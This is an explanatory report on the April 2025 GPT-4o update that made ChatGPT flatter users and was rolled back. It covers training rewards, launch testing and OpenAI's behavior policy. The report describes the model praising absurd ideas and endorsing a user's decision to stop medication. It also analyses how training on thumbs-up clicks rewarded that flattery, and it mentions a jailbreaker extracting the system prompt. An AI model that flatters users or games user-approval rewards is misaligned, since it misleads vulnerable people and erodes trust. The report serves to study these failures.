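# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: how user metrics and behavior policy shaped ChatGPT's character

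## The April 2025 update and the terms needed to follow it

OpenAI is the artificial intelligence company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT. In April 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which the company had introduced in May 2024 and revised several times since. OpenAI released another revision in late April, and within a weekend users were complaining that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

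The first of them, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. That figure covers all users in a typical week, so it doesn't measure how many people used the faulty version. But GPT-4o was the default model, and the faulty version was in general use for about three days before OpenAI began to remove it.

### From rollout to rollback

Most of the dates come from the second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the new version to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, which is why many reports give only the later date. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle and gave it little prominence. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its public list of changes, first covers the saving of memories and problem-solving in science and mathematics. It then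 mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were supposed to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was more enthusiastic, writing on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reproduced his post the same day.

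OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days, while complaints spread on X and Reddit. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman conceded that day that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). His criticism therefore covered at least one version older than the April one.

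Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, a set of written instructions, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable during the swap. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users were already back on the older version, from late March, and that paying users would follow, probably later that day (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update*, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the April version was called HH internally and the March version GG.

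OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, saying it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it said several changes had together weakened its main safeguard against flattery.

### What users posted

The exchanges that made the update notorious ranged from silly to alarming. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Another, who posts on X as frye, asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. ChatGPT cited his thoughtfulness and his questions and told him that "you might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted.

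In a third case, a user told GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful" and told the user that they were "stepping into something very big" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). In a fourth, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication with the words "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on that case when the BBC asked (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*).

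All four examples come from users' own posts. The prophet and medication exchanges are known only from screenshots that nobody outside the conversations has verified, and neither newspaper says that it checked the other two. A screenshot can leave out earlier messages or custom instructions (standing requests that a user writes about how ChatGPT should answer), and either could cause the flattery. A fifth case is a little better documented because the user also published the prompt. In it, a Reddit user got GPT-4o to call a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" an act of genius. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on Willison's software blog, drew attention to the prompt, which anyone who doubted the story could try while the April version was still running.

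The Journal's article also notes that people on X and Reddit had begun baiting the bot into ridiculous answers. In a second medication exchange, the user claims to have left their family over radio signals coming through the walls. The X account AISafetyMemes had written this message as a test, and VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) presents it as an example prompt. ChatGPT's answer, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", is still worrying, since a person in real distress might type much the same thing. Posts that people selected because they were shocking cannot show how often the model answered this way, but there is little dispute that it did. OpenAI itself wrote that the update had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

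### The system prompt and its limits

A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that a company places before a conversation. Users do not normally see it, but the model processes it together with what they type. If the company adds the line "keep answers short", answers get shorter without any retraining, which is why OpenAI could use the system prompt to change ChatGPT's behavior on a Sunday night.

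OpenAI did not publish the wording of the system prompt, but a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks chatbots into doing what their makers forbid) extracted the text from before and after the change. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the two versions side by side. The earlier version included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The replacement included instructions to combine warmth with honesty, and added: "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

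OpenAI confirmed that the old sentence had not caused the trouble, according to a correction by Willison, who had at first blamed it. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had encouraged that idea on Monday when he wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Willison's correction added that, according to other observers, the sentence had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction that was there well before the flattery got out of hand cannot by itself explain why it did so that weekend. OpenAI also replaced the whole model a day after fixing the prompt, which is consistent with the sentence not being the cause.

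Joanne Jang led the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and character. In a Reddit question-and-answer session just after the rollback, she called system prompts too blunt a tool for behavior such as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) summarizes a more technical explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. He said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine a large language model's output, and an instruction can't simply switch it off.

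### How training shapes a model's answers

A model like GPT-4o first learns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal answers written by people or existing models. A training example might pair a question about a rash with a clear, careful reply that suggests seeing a doctor.

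The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training software adjusts the model so that responses like the highly rated ones become more likely and responses like the poorly rated ones become less likely. Over many prompts, these small adjustments add up to something a user would recognize as a manner or a character.

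Each such score is a reward signal, and OpenAI combines several. Among the things it tries to score are whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. These can pull in different directions, and then the weight of each signal settles the matter. Take the cereal cafe again, with invented numbers, since OpenAI has not published its own, and with only two signals, accuracy and user approval:

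- A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, a gushing answer 0.5 and 0.9.
- With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the candid answer totals 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 and the gushing one 0.58, so training favors candor.
- With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals become 0.60 and 0.74, and training favors gushing.

The two answers are the same in the second and third lines, and so are the users' opinions of them. By changing the weights, whoever sets them has changed the model's character, perhaps without meaning to. In practice the effect is harder to foresee than in this example, because OpenAI tests many small adjustments to its training separately before combining them in one model.

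### What OpenAI learns from users, and from its own testers

In this report, "user metrics" means three kinds of information about users' reactions that recur in accounts of the April update. One is thumbs data, the clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. For example, someone who asks for a recipe in metric units and gets a wrong quantity might click thumbs-down. Another is the side-by-side preference, a user's choice between two answers shown together, such as two drafts of a wedding toast. BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* points out that ChatGPT routinely asks users for such choices.

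The return rate is the share of users who come back daily or weekly. A person who opens ChatGPT on Monday and again on Tuesday raises the daily figure, whatever they thought of its answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the return rate had become an important measure inside OpenAI by April 2025. The company's spokeswoman defended the attention to it by saying that people come back to a product they find useful. That is surely true of many users, but people also come back to things that merely please them, and both kinds of visit raise the rate equally.

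OpenAI tests a new version of the model in several ways before releasing it to everyone. It runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality that need no live users. It also runs safety evaluations, some of which are launch-blocking, meaning that a bad enough result alone stops the release. In April 2025 these focused on the harm a malicious user could do with the model.

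Expert testers are OpenAI staff who talk with a candidate version and judge how it behaves. The company informally calls this a "vibe check" and describes the testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well but also rely on taste. A tester might give the candidate a mediocre short story and notice that it now praises the story more warmly than it deserves. The check produces no score, which makes its findings easy to discount.

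In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. If people with the new version click thumbs-up more often, prefer its answers in side-by-side comparisons and return on more days, the new version has done better in the test. OpenAI launched the April update after its A/B tests looked good, although some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

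### Two uses of the same metric

A thumbs-up can serve two purposes, one of which is to train the model. Suppose many users click it when ChatGPT praises their business plans. If OpenAI uses those clicks as a training reward, reinforcement learning changes the model so that praise becomes more likely in later conversations, including those with people who have never rated a response. This can happen without any employee deciding that the model should praise people more.

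If OpenAI uses the clicks as a launch criterion, it compares two finished versions of the model without changing either. When one has collected more thumbs-up than the other, someone must judge whether that is a good enough reason to release it, and can decide against it.

OpenAI's two posts and the newspapers' sources indicate which metric served which purpose for GPT-4o.

| User metric | Training reward | Launch criterion |
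|---|---|---|
| Thumbs data | Yes; the April update added a reward signal of this kind (OpenAI) | Yes, through A/B tests (OpenAI) |
| Side-by-side preference | Yes, for updates to GPT-4o in general, according to people involved in training (Mint) | Yes, through A/B tests (OpenAI) |
| Return rate | Not reported | Yes, according to employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries); OpenAI speaks of "usage patterns" |

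A flawed metric does different damage as a launch criterion than as a training reward. A flawed launch criterion can only lead to the wrong choice among the available versions, and a manager who distrusts it can overrule it that afternoon. If the metric is a training reward, it helps determine how those versions behave, and fixing the problem requires changing the reward weights and training again.

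When OpenAI uses the same metric to train a model and to evaluate it, the metric is also no longer much of a check on the training. A version trained partly on thumbs-up clicks will tend to collect them in an A/B test. That result is real, but it is weak evidence that the training went well. OpenAI needs a separate source of judgment for that, and its expert testers were providing one in April 2025.

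The users who clicked had some influence on the model, and so did the employees who chose and weighted the reward signals, the people who wrote the Model Spec, and whoever approved the launch despite the testers' doubts. No one has been publicly named as the approver. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written three months later by four former technology officials of US government agencies, lists who was accountable for authorizing the release as an open question. That question is part of a larger one about who decided what ChatGPT was like that week.

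## OpenAI's two published explanations

OpenAI and its staff gave three explanations for the flattery within five days. On 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin blamed the system message, an explanation that neither of the company's posts repeated. On 29 April, the company blamed its attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it described several changes to the model's training that had combined badly, and a decision to launch that it now regretted. Most of what outsiders know about the training and the launch comes from this last account.

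### The post of 29 April

In its short first post, OpenAI wrote that it had tried to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective", but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may click thumbs-up when ChatGPT lavishly praises a draft of their novel. That click records their first reaction, but not their lower opinion of the praise six months later, when every literary agent has turned the book down.

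To fix the problem, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That might help the novelist, but it would do less for someone whose delusions ChatGPT supports, because it still measures user approval, only later, and that person may be satisfied for months. OpenAI mentioned neither the A/B test nor the expert testers' doubts in this post, so readers could not yet know that anyone had weighed one against the other.

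OpenAI also argued that a single default personality can't suit every ChatGPT user, and it promised to let users choose among several. Joanne Jang made the same argument in her Reddit session. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*, she called a default that all users would find palatable "not feasible but we need to get somewhere", and thought ready-made personalities would be easier to grasp than "30 sliders on traits". In another answer, which Georgetown Law quotes, she said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. That admission is more relevant to sycophancy than the plan for presets is. Presets can serve users who prefer a chatty or a terse assistant, but a person who is about to stop taking medication needs much the same advice from every preset.

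OpenAI's posts of 29 April and 2 May do not quite match on thumbs data. The first described the clicks as something OpenAI ordinarily uses to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. The second said the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had collected the clicks for a couple of years, and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, read the sentence the same way. OpenAI did not write that it was the first. It may have used thumbs data in another way before, such as to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, and made it a separate reward signal only with this update. Both posts would then be accurate, but OpenAI gave too little detail to confirm this.

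### How the training went wrong

OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data with others that the company did not name. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

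OpenAI described only one change in any detail, the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It defended the idea on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said it believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", though it never said what that signal measures. It also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had "likely" amplified the shift.

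A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that seem harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose that before the update a candid answer gets 0.10 more total reward than a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.04 in favor of flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still scores 0.06 higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and reinforcement learning begins to make flattery more likely. The primary signal and its weight are unchanged, but the signal is no longer large enough to determine which answer scores higher.

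With these numbers, a sycophancy test would have given some warning, because each change alone removes 40 percent of candor's lead. OpenAI had no such test in its deployment process. The calculation fits the thumbs data better than it fits the other changes, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can serve directly as a reward. OpenAI did not explain how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal.

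In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, proposed part of the mechanism missing from OpenAI's explanations. During reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers that no user has rated, so he inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model, a second model that predicts whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. This one would have to learn from single answers, each with a click attached, which Lambert considers unusual but feasible. He suspects that it proved too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one", that is, raise whichever score is easiest to raise. "Always" is too strong, since the weights on the rewards also matter, but flattery is certainly easier to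 produce than a correct diagnosis of someone's business plan. Lambert inferred all of this from two sentences by OpenAI, and he signals his uncertainty with "it seems as if".

He also wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down in frustration, often because an answer failed, while the reasons for a thumbs-up are less clear and may include having enjoyed a compliment. OpenAI's defense of the signal covers only the thumbs-down. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company by then, who suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. All thumbs data comes from users rating answers to their own prompts. A hired rater judging feedback on a stranger's poem has no stake in hearing that the poem is good.

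OpenAI was most cautious about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases" but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert takes this to mean that some users' stored facts and custom instructions aggravated the flattery, while most users' made no difference. He points out that such effects are hard to test for because OpenAI would have to invent a range of realistic users, each with a history. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, expects memory to matter more than OpenAI allowed. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he reasons that a model with memory can better predict what a particular user would like to hear. His prediction is plausible, but he has no data to support it.

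OpenAI was right to hedge its explanations, given the evidence it published. Because the rollback removed every change at once, it is good evidence that something in the update made the model more flattering, but it gives no evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI could have tested this by training a version without the thumbs reward and comparing it with the released one, or by measuring sycophancy in the versions with single changes, but it reported neither experiment.

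Altman's complaint of 27 April, which Windows Central printed in full, also fits the account badly. He saw "some very good parts" in the personality but blamed "the last couple of" updates for the flattery. If he meant that literally, the March version was already too flattering, and the primary signal had not been holding sycophancy in check very well before OpenAI added the thumbs reward. OpenAI claimed only that the April update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", which is compatible with this reading. It did not say how sycophantic the restored version was.

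### Why the checks before launch failed

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and OpenAI had focused most of them on malicious users. In the April conversations, the problem was the model's answers to users who meant no harm. OpenAI also tested how its models respond to questions about suicide and health. It did not say how the April version had done, or whether those tests included users who announce a bad decision and hope for approval, as the Reddit user who had stopped taking medication did. The company also tested for hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress from one model to the next, and a bad result did not by itself stop a release.

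OpenAI also checks frontier models for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and does red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It did not say whether it had done either for the April update. The severe-risk checks would have been unlikely to reveal flattery.

The offline evaluations had "generally looked good", including those on behavior. OpenAI conceded that they were not broad or deep enough and that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching mirroring (a model's copying of the user's manner) and emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The Model Spec also already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, cited this before the rollback when he told Fortune (2025)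 that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". After the 2 May post, he praised the company for admitting plainly that it had run no sycophancy evaluation, and hoped that it would now write one for every goal in the Spec.

The small group of users who got the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI says the test lacked "the right signals" to measure sycophancy in enough detail. Part of the difficulty is that an A/B test compares averages. If 99 users in 100 find the new version slightly more pleasant and click accordingly, the average improves even if the hundredth, in the middle of a manic episode, is told that quitting medication is brave. That user may well have clicked thumbs-up too. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.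 The A/B result would then have been correct about most conversations but useless for the ones that caused the scandal. OpenAI admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although people had begun to use ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Their reports were too vague to treat as a warning that OpenAI ignored, since a change of tone could have meant only more exclamation marks. In hindsight, they had probably noticed the flattery without identifying it as such. Lambert suggests that people inside AI companies might overlook such a fault partly because many of them work with carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, and so rarely use it as an ordinary user does.

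### The decision to launch

OpenAI described a choice between releasing the update and withholding it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B test results. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later judged that this was "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed a problem that its other measurements had missed.

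Lambert sympathizes somewhat with the people who made this call. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them would have been favorable. Researchers make their careers by raising scores, so they find it hard to let a feeling outweigh a number. But he thinks they should have done so, and cites advice from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos reasoned that in such cases the company is usually measuring the wrong thing, which is close to what OpenAI concluded.

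Mowshowitz is harsher. He argues that a company whose testers say a model feels wrong must at least find out why before launching it, and he would let the testers veto a release until someone changes their minds. On this argument, OpenAI could also have waited a week while the testers worked out what was bothering them, an option it left out when it described the choice as launching or withholding the update. OpenAI has given no reason why a personality update was urgent.

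A veto would also have drawbacks. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out well. Their unease is a strong signal if they object to one candidate in ten, but close to noise if someone objects to every candidate. In the second case, the April decision looks more reasonable at the time OpenAI made it. Even so, a short delay to investigate is a much smaller setback than a public withdrawal.

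### What OpenAI promised

The two posts list many intended remedies. OpenAI set no deadlines and few measurable targets for them, so the last column of the table gives a reasonable test for each.

| Promise | Date of post | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback | 29 April | OpenAI names a long-term measure and explains how it affects training or launches |
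| Steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts | 29 April | Later versions flatter less than the April version on the same test |
| Build more guardrails for honesty and transparency | 29 April | OpenAI describes the guardrails and reports their effect |
| Let users give real-time feedback and choose among default personalities | 29 April | Both features reach ordinary users |
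| Explore "broader, democratic feedback" on default behavior | 29 April | A public consultation changes a default |
| Let more users test models before launch, in some cases through an opt-in "alpha" phase | Both | Volunteers try a version while OpenAI can still change or cancel it |
| Approve behavior explicitly for each launch, and treat behavior problems as launch-blocking | 2 May | OpenAI holds back a version for its behavior although its A/B results are good |
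| Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process | 2 May | OpenAI publishes scores and the threshold for stopping a launch |
| Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight | 2 May | Testers' doubts delay or alter a release |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | 2 May | The new tests flag the withdrawn April version when OpenAI runs them on it |
| Evaluate adherence to the Model Spec better | 2 May | Each principle in the Spec has a test, with published results |
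| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | 2 May | Release notes list limitations as well as improvements |
| Make personal advice a more meaningful part of safety work | 2 May | Launch-blocking tests include long personal conversations |

Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, such as those to offer several personalities in ChatGPT and to mention limitations in the release notes. The most important promise, to block a launch over behavior "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", is much harder to verify because a model that OpenAI never releases usually leaves no public trace. Mowshowitz welcomed that promise as a form of the veto he wanted, though he was astonished that it had not been the rule before.

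OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. Mowshowitz looked for such a promise and found none; he would use the data to evaluate models but never to train them. Lowe thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that no reward should come from users at all. He reasoned that a model that learns to exploit users' reactions learns to manipulate people, while exploiting a mathematics test leads it to produce some bad mathematics. OpenAI took a milder position, calling user feedback "critical to our decisions" and saying its mistake was in how it interpreted that feedback.

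OpenAI bases its promise on communication on the admission that it "didn't proactively announce" the April update. This is slightly odd, because Altman had announced the update on X the day the rollout finished. But users had no description of how the model's personality had changed.

### The posts as technical disclosure

Willison had called the 29 April post "relatively thin" and thought its content was less notable than the fact that OpenAI had published anything about the bug on its news site. The longer post delighted him. He compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails to trace how the failure got past each safeguard. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert expected people to cite the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading AI company decides to release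 a model, and hoped other companies would build on it.

Their praise is fair. Companies seldom admit that they had no test for a fault their own policy warned against, or that they launched a product despite their own experts' doubts. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing these admissions, so they are the most reliable part of the two posts. That reasoning doesn't extend to everything else in the posts, because a company can admit a mistake and still describe it as gently as possible. Saying that it trusted the wrong evidence, for example, is gentler than saying that it wanted growth. Several employees later gave reporters a less flattering account of the launch.

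OpenAI published none of the numbers that the causal account needs. It did not disclose the weights of its reward signals, how much more sycophantic the April version was than the March one, how many people took part in the A/B test, or by what margin they preferred the new model. That margin matters for judging the decision, because launching over the testers' doubts for a 1 percent rise in thumbs-up clicks is a different kind of error from doing so for a 20 percent rise. OpenAI also wrote "we" throughout, without identifying the testers who objected or the people who overruled them.

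A Georgetown Law brief states that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", which is more specific than anything the company wrote. OpenAI said that it had added a signal and that the primary one had lost influence, which it could have done without raising any existing weight. The brief also notes that by late July OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. John Pressman, an AI commentator, complained that he could not tell from the 2 May post whether the episode was a deployment blunder or a "five alarm fire". Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had disclosed enough about the launch decision to justify alarm, and that the real uncertainty was about how the flattery had got into the model.

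Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed OpenAI made the change intentionally and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He disagrees, arguing that OpenAI made an error in training and evaluation. He says the people who train model behavior at the leading companies told him that keeping users coming back "isn't remotely on their radar". The 2 May post gives him some support, because it says OpenAI discovered a blind spot in its tests, which suggests the flattery was unintended. But his informants train models, and OpenAI says its mistake was partly in the decision to launch. The people who approve releases may think about retention a good deal even if the people who write the rewards never do.

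## What the written behavior policy required

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applied both to the people who trained the April model and to the people who approved its release. The version dated 11 April, which contains a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", had been public for 13 days when the update began to reach users. OpenAI linked to this version in its post of 29 April, so there is little doubt that it applied.

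### The rule on sycophancy

OpenAI put its rule against sycophancy directly after its rule against lying, on the grounds that sycophancy erodes trust. The assistant is there to help people and should not flatter them or always take their side. On objective questions, the facts in its answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. It may ask why a user holds a view, or sympathize with it, but should not change its position merely to agree. On subjective questions, such as a request to critique someone's work, it should explain its reasoning and give constructive feedback, acting as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

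In one of the three short examples that follow, a user asks about a one-sentence definition of the US electoral college and adds that the definition seems "kind of bad". In the approved answer, the model calls the definition accurate and short, then lists what a fuller one could include. OpenAI rejected an answer that calls the definition great and would change nothing, and labeled it sycophantic, although it contradicts the user. It also rejected an answer that vaguely agrees with the user's complaint, but labeled that one only "Not constructive". Readers who had just seen the rule against changing stance to please the user might have expected the opposite labels. In a simpler example, about politics, a user asks the model which president it prefers, and the model should not reply that it likes whichever one the user likes.

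The remaining example concerns a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room at 10:30 pm, which doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The rejected answer only praises the poem. The approved answer is also mostly praise (it finds "a unique and evocative moment" in the poem), but it suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions the syllable pattern. OpenAI's only stated objection to the rejected answer is that it doesn't mention the pattern. The rule therefore allows plenty of warmth, and an answer can break it by leaving out one sentence. Few users would click thumbs-down over that omission, and a tester could easily miss it.

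OpenAI gave each rule a level of authority. Platform rules ranked highest, and neither users nor developers (the businesses that build on OpenAI's models) could override them. Below them were the developer, user and guideline levels. The sycophancy rule was at user level, so a nervous job applicant could switch it off by explicitly asking for nothing but encouragement. Context alone could override a guideline, but not this rule. The old system prompt's instruction to match the user's vibe formally outranked the sycophancy rule, because system messages had platform authority. But the model could have followed both, since matching someone's mood doesn't require flattering them.

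Several other passages in the policy support the rule against sycophancy. In a platform-level section, OpenAI compared the model to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything and may politely object when a request runs against the user's interests. The policy also ruled out white lies, such as telling a user who has cheated on a girlfriend that she is sure to forgive them.

OpenAI had already drawn attention to this part of the policy in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced a major revision that February and listed critical feedback among the things people had asked for. This complicates any simple contrast between what users want and what the policy requires, because the same person may ask for criticism in a survey and click thumbs-up on a compliment.

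### Engagement and dependence

The April version of the policy has no rule about time spent in ChatGPT, return rates or emotional dependence. Its "Be engaging" guideline is about conversational manner. The model should notice when a user wants company or entertainment, show curiosity and ask follow-up questions, but be efficient when the user has a task to finish.

The model should also avoid ending a conversation before the user does. When a user mentions plans to watch a movie that night, OpenAI approves of asking whether they have picked one and rejects "Have fun" because it suggests the conversation is over. When another user calls the model their favorite AI, the model says in the approved reply that it looks forward to "many more conversations together".

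These are ordinary good manners in a single chat, but a model that follows them with hundreds of millions of people will probably lengthen some conversations. OpenAI had written nothing to offset this for someone who already talks to ChatGPT for hours every night. Its closest guidance was to suggest support groups, therapists or trusted friends to people who are grieving or in distress.

### Two April answers under the rules

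The Spec would have the model act as a sounding board for a business idea such as the soggy cereal cafe. A compliant answer could play along with the joke and still point out that most people dislike soggy cereal. It might add that a novelty cafe needs customers who return after the novelty wears off, and that a weekend stall would test demand more cheaply than a lease. The model would not have to talk the user out of the plan. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI approves of helping someone write a business plan for a tobacco company without an ethics lecture. Even ChatGPT's phrase "has potential" would have been acceptable with enough criticism alongside it.

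More rules applied to the model's reply to the Reddit user who had stopped taking medication. In conversations about mental health, the model was not supposed to give unrealistic reassurance, normalize harmful behavior or recommend specific medication. On any medical question, it was supposed to give information and suggest a professional where appropriate. A compliant answer might have acknowledged that the decision was difficult, explained that stopping some medicines suddenly can cause withdrawal or bring symptoms back, and urged the user to call whoever prescribed the medication. It could also have asked how the user was feeling.

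A model following the Spec would not have scolded users. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who takes fentanyl twice a week asks whether that is bad. The approved answer explains the risk of overdose and suggests talking to a healthcare provider. The rejected answer opens by refusing to endorse the habit "in good conscience".

In the mental health section, OpenAI told the model to reinforce positive behavior with sentences such as "It takes a lot of strength to reach out about this". The bad answer, "I am so proud of you", offered similar praise for abandoning treatment. To follow the policy, the model had to recognize that asking for help deserves praise and that abandoning treatment may not, but a reward for pleasing the user would encourage it to praise both.

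### How the rule could affect a release

A published rule affects a model only if someone uses it in training or testing. OpenAI used reward signals meant to score, among other things, how well responses followed the Spec, but it has not published how much weight this received. The sycophancy rule was a very small part of the Spec, whose February version ran to 63 pages, according to The Decoder. Even if OpenAI gave the whole document heavy weight, this rule might have received little.

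On 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs data as a way of teaching models to apply the Spec. If so, users' clicks helped determine what the rule meant in practice, as well as competing with it. The rule calls for constructive feedback but leaves the amount of criticism to judgment. If amateur poets give a thumbs-up to answers that leave out comments about syllables, training teaches the model to treat constructive feedback as praise.

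According to OpenAI, part of the expert testers' job before launch was also to judge whether a candidate model's answers fitted the Spec's values. The testers were probably better than any automated test at noticing a subtle breach, but OpenAI could launch a model despite their objections.

OpenAI was also using the Spec, to some extent, as a basis for evaluations before the April update. In February, it said it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well models followed each principle, using models to generate them and experts to review them. Preliminary results showed significant improvement over its best system of May 2024, with considerable room left, and OpenAI released the prompts publicly. But the deployment process included no sycophancy test, according to OpenAI. In its 2 May post, the company said it had extensive evaluations of safety and of how models rank conflicting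 instructions, and was still working on areas those evaluations did not cover.

The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy also did not give anyone the power to block a release. OpenAI had written a detailed procedure for how the model should handle conflicting instructions in a conversation, but it had published no equivalent for managers who had to choose between a version of ChatGPT that better followed the Spec and one that did better in the A/B test. OpenAI had also stated in the Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, which openly allowed for releasing a model that fell short.

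Georgetown Law's brief is more severe, citing the sycophancy rule alongside OpenAI's public promises of "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation" and saying that the company deployed the update "despite recognized issues". The complaint about measurement is fair, given the missing test. But "recognized issues" is too strong, because the testers had noticed only that something felt off.

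### Later commitments

Three months after the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal was not to hold people's attention. It said that instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks, it cared more about whether users left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a good sign.

OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success, but said it still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. Dependent users raise the return rate as much as satisfied ones do.

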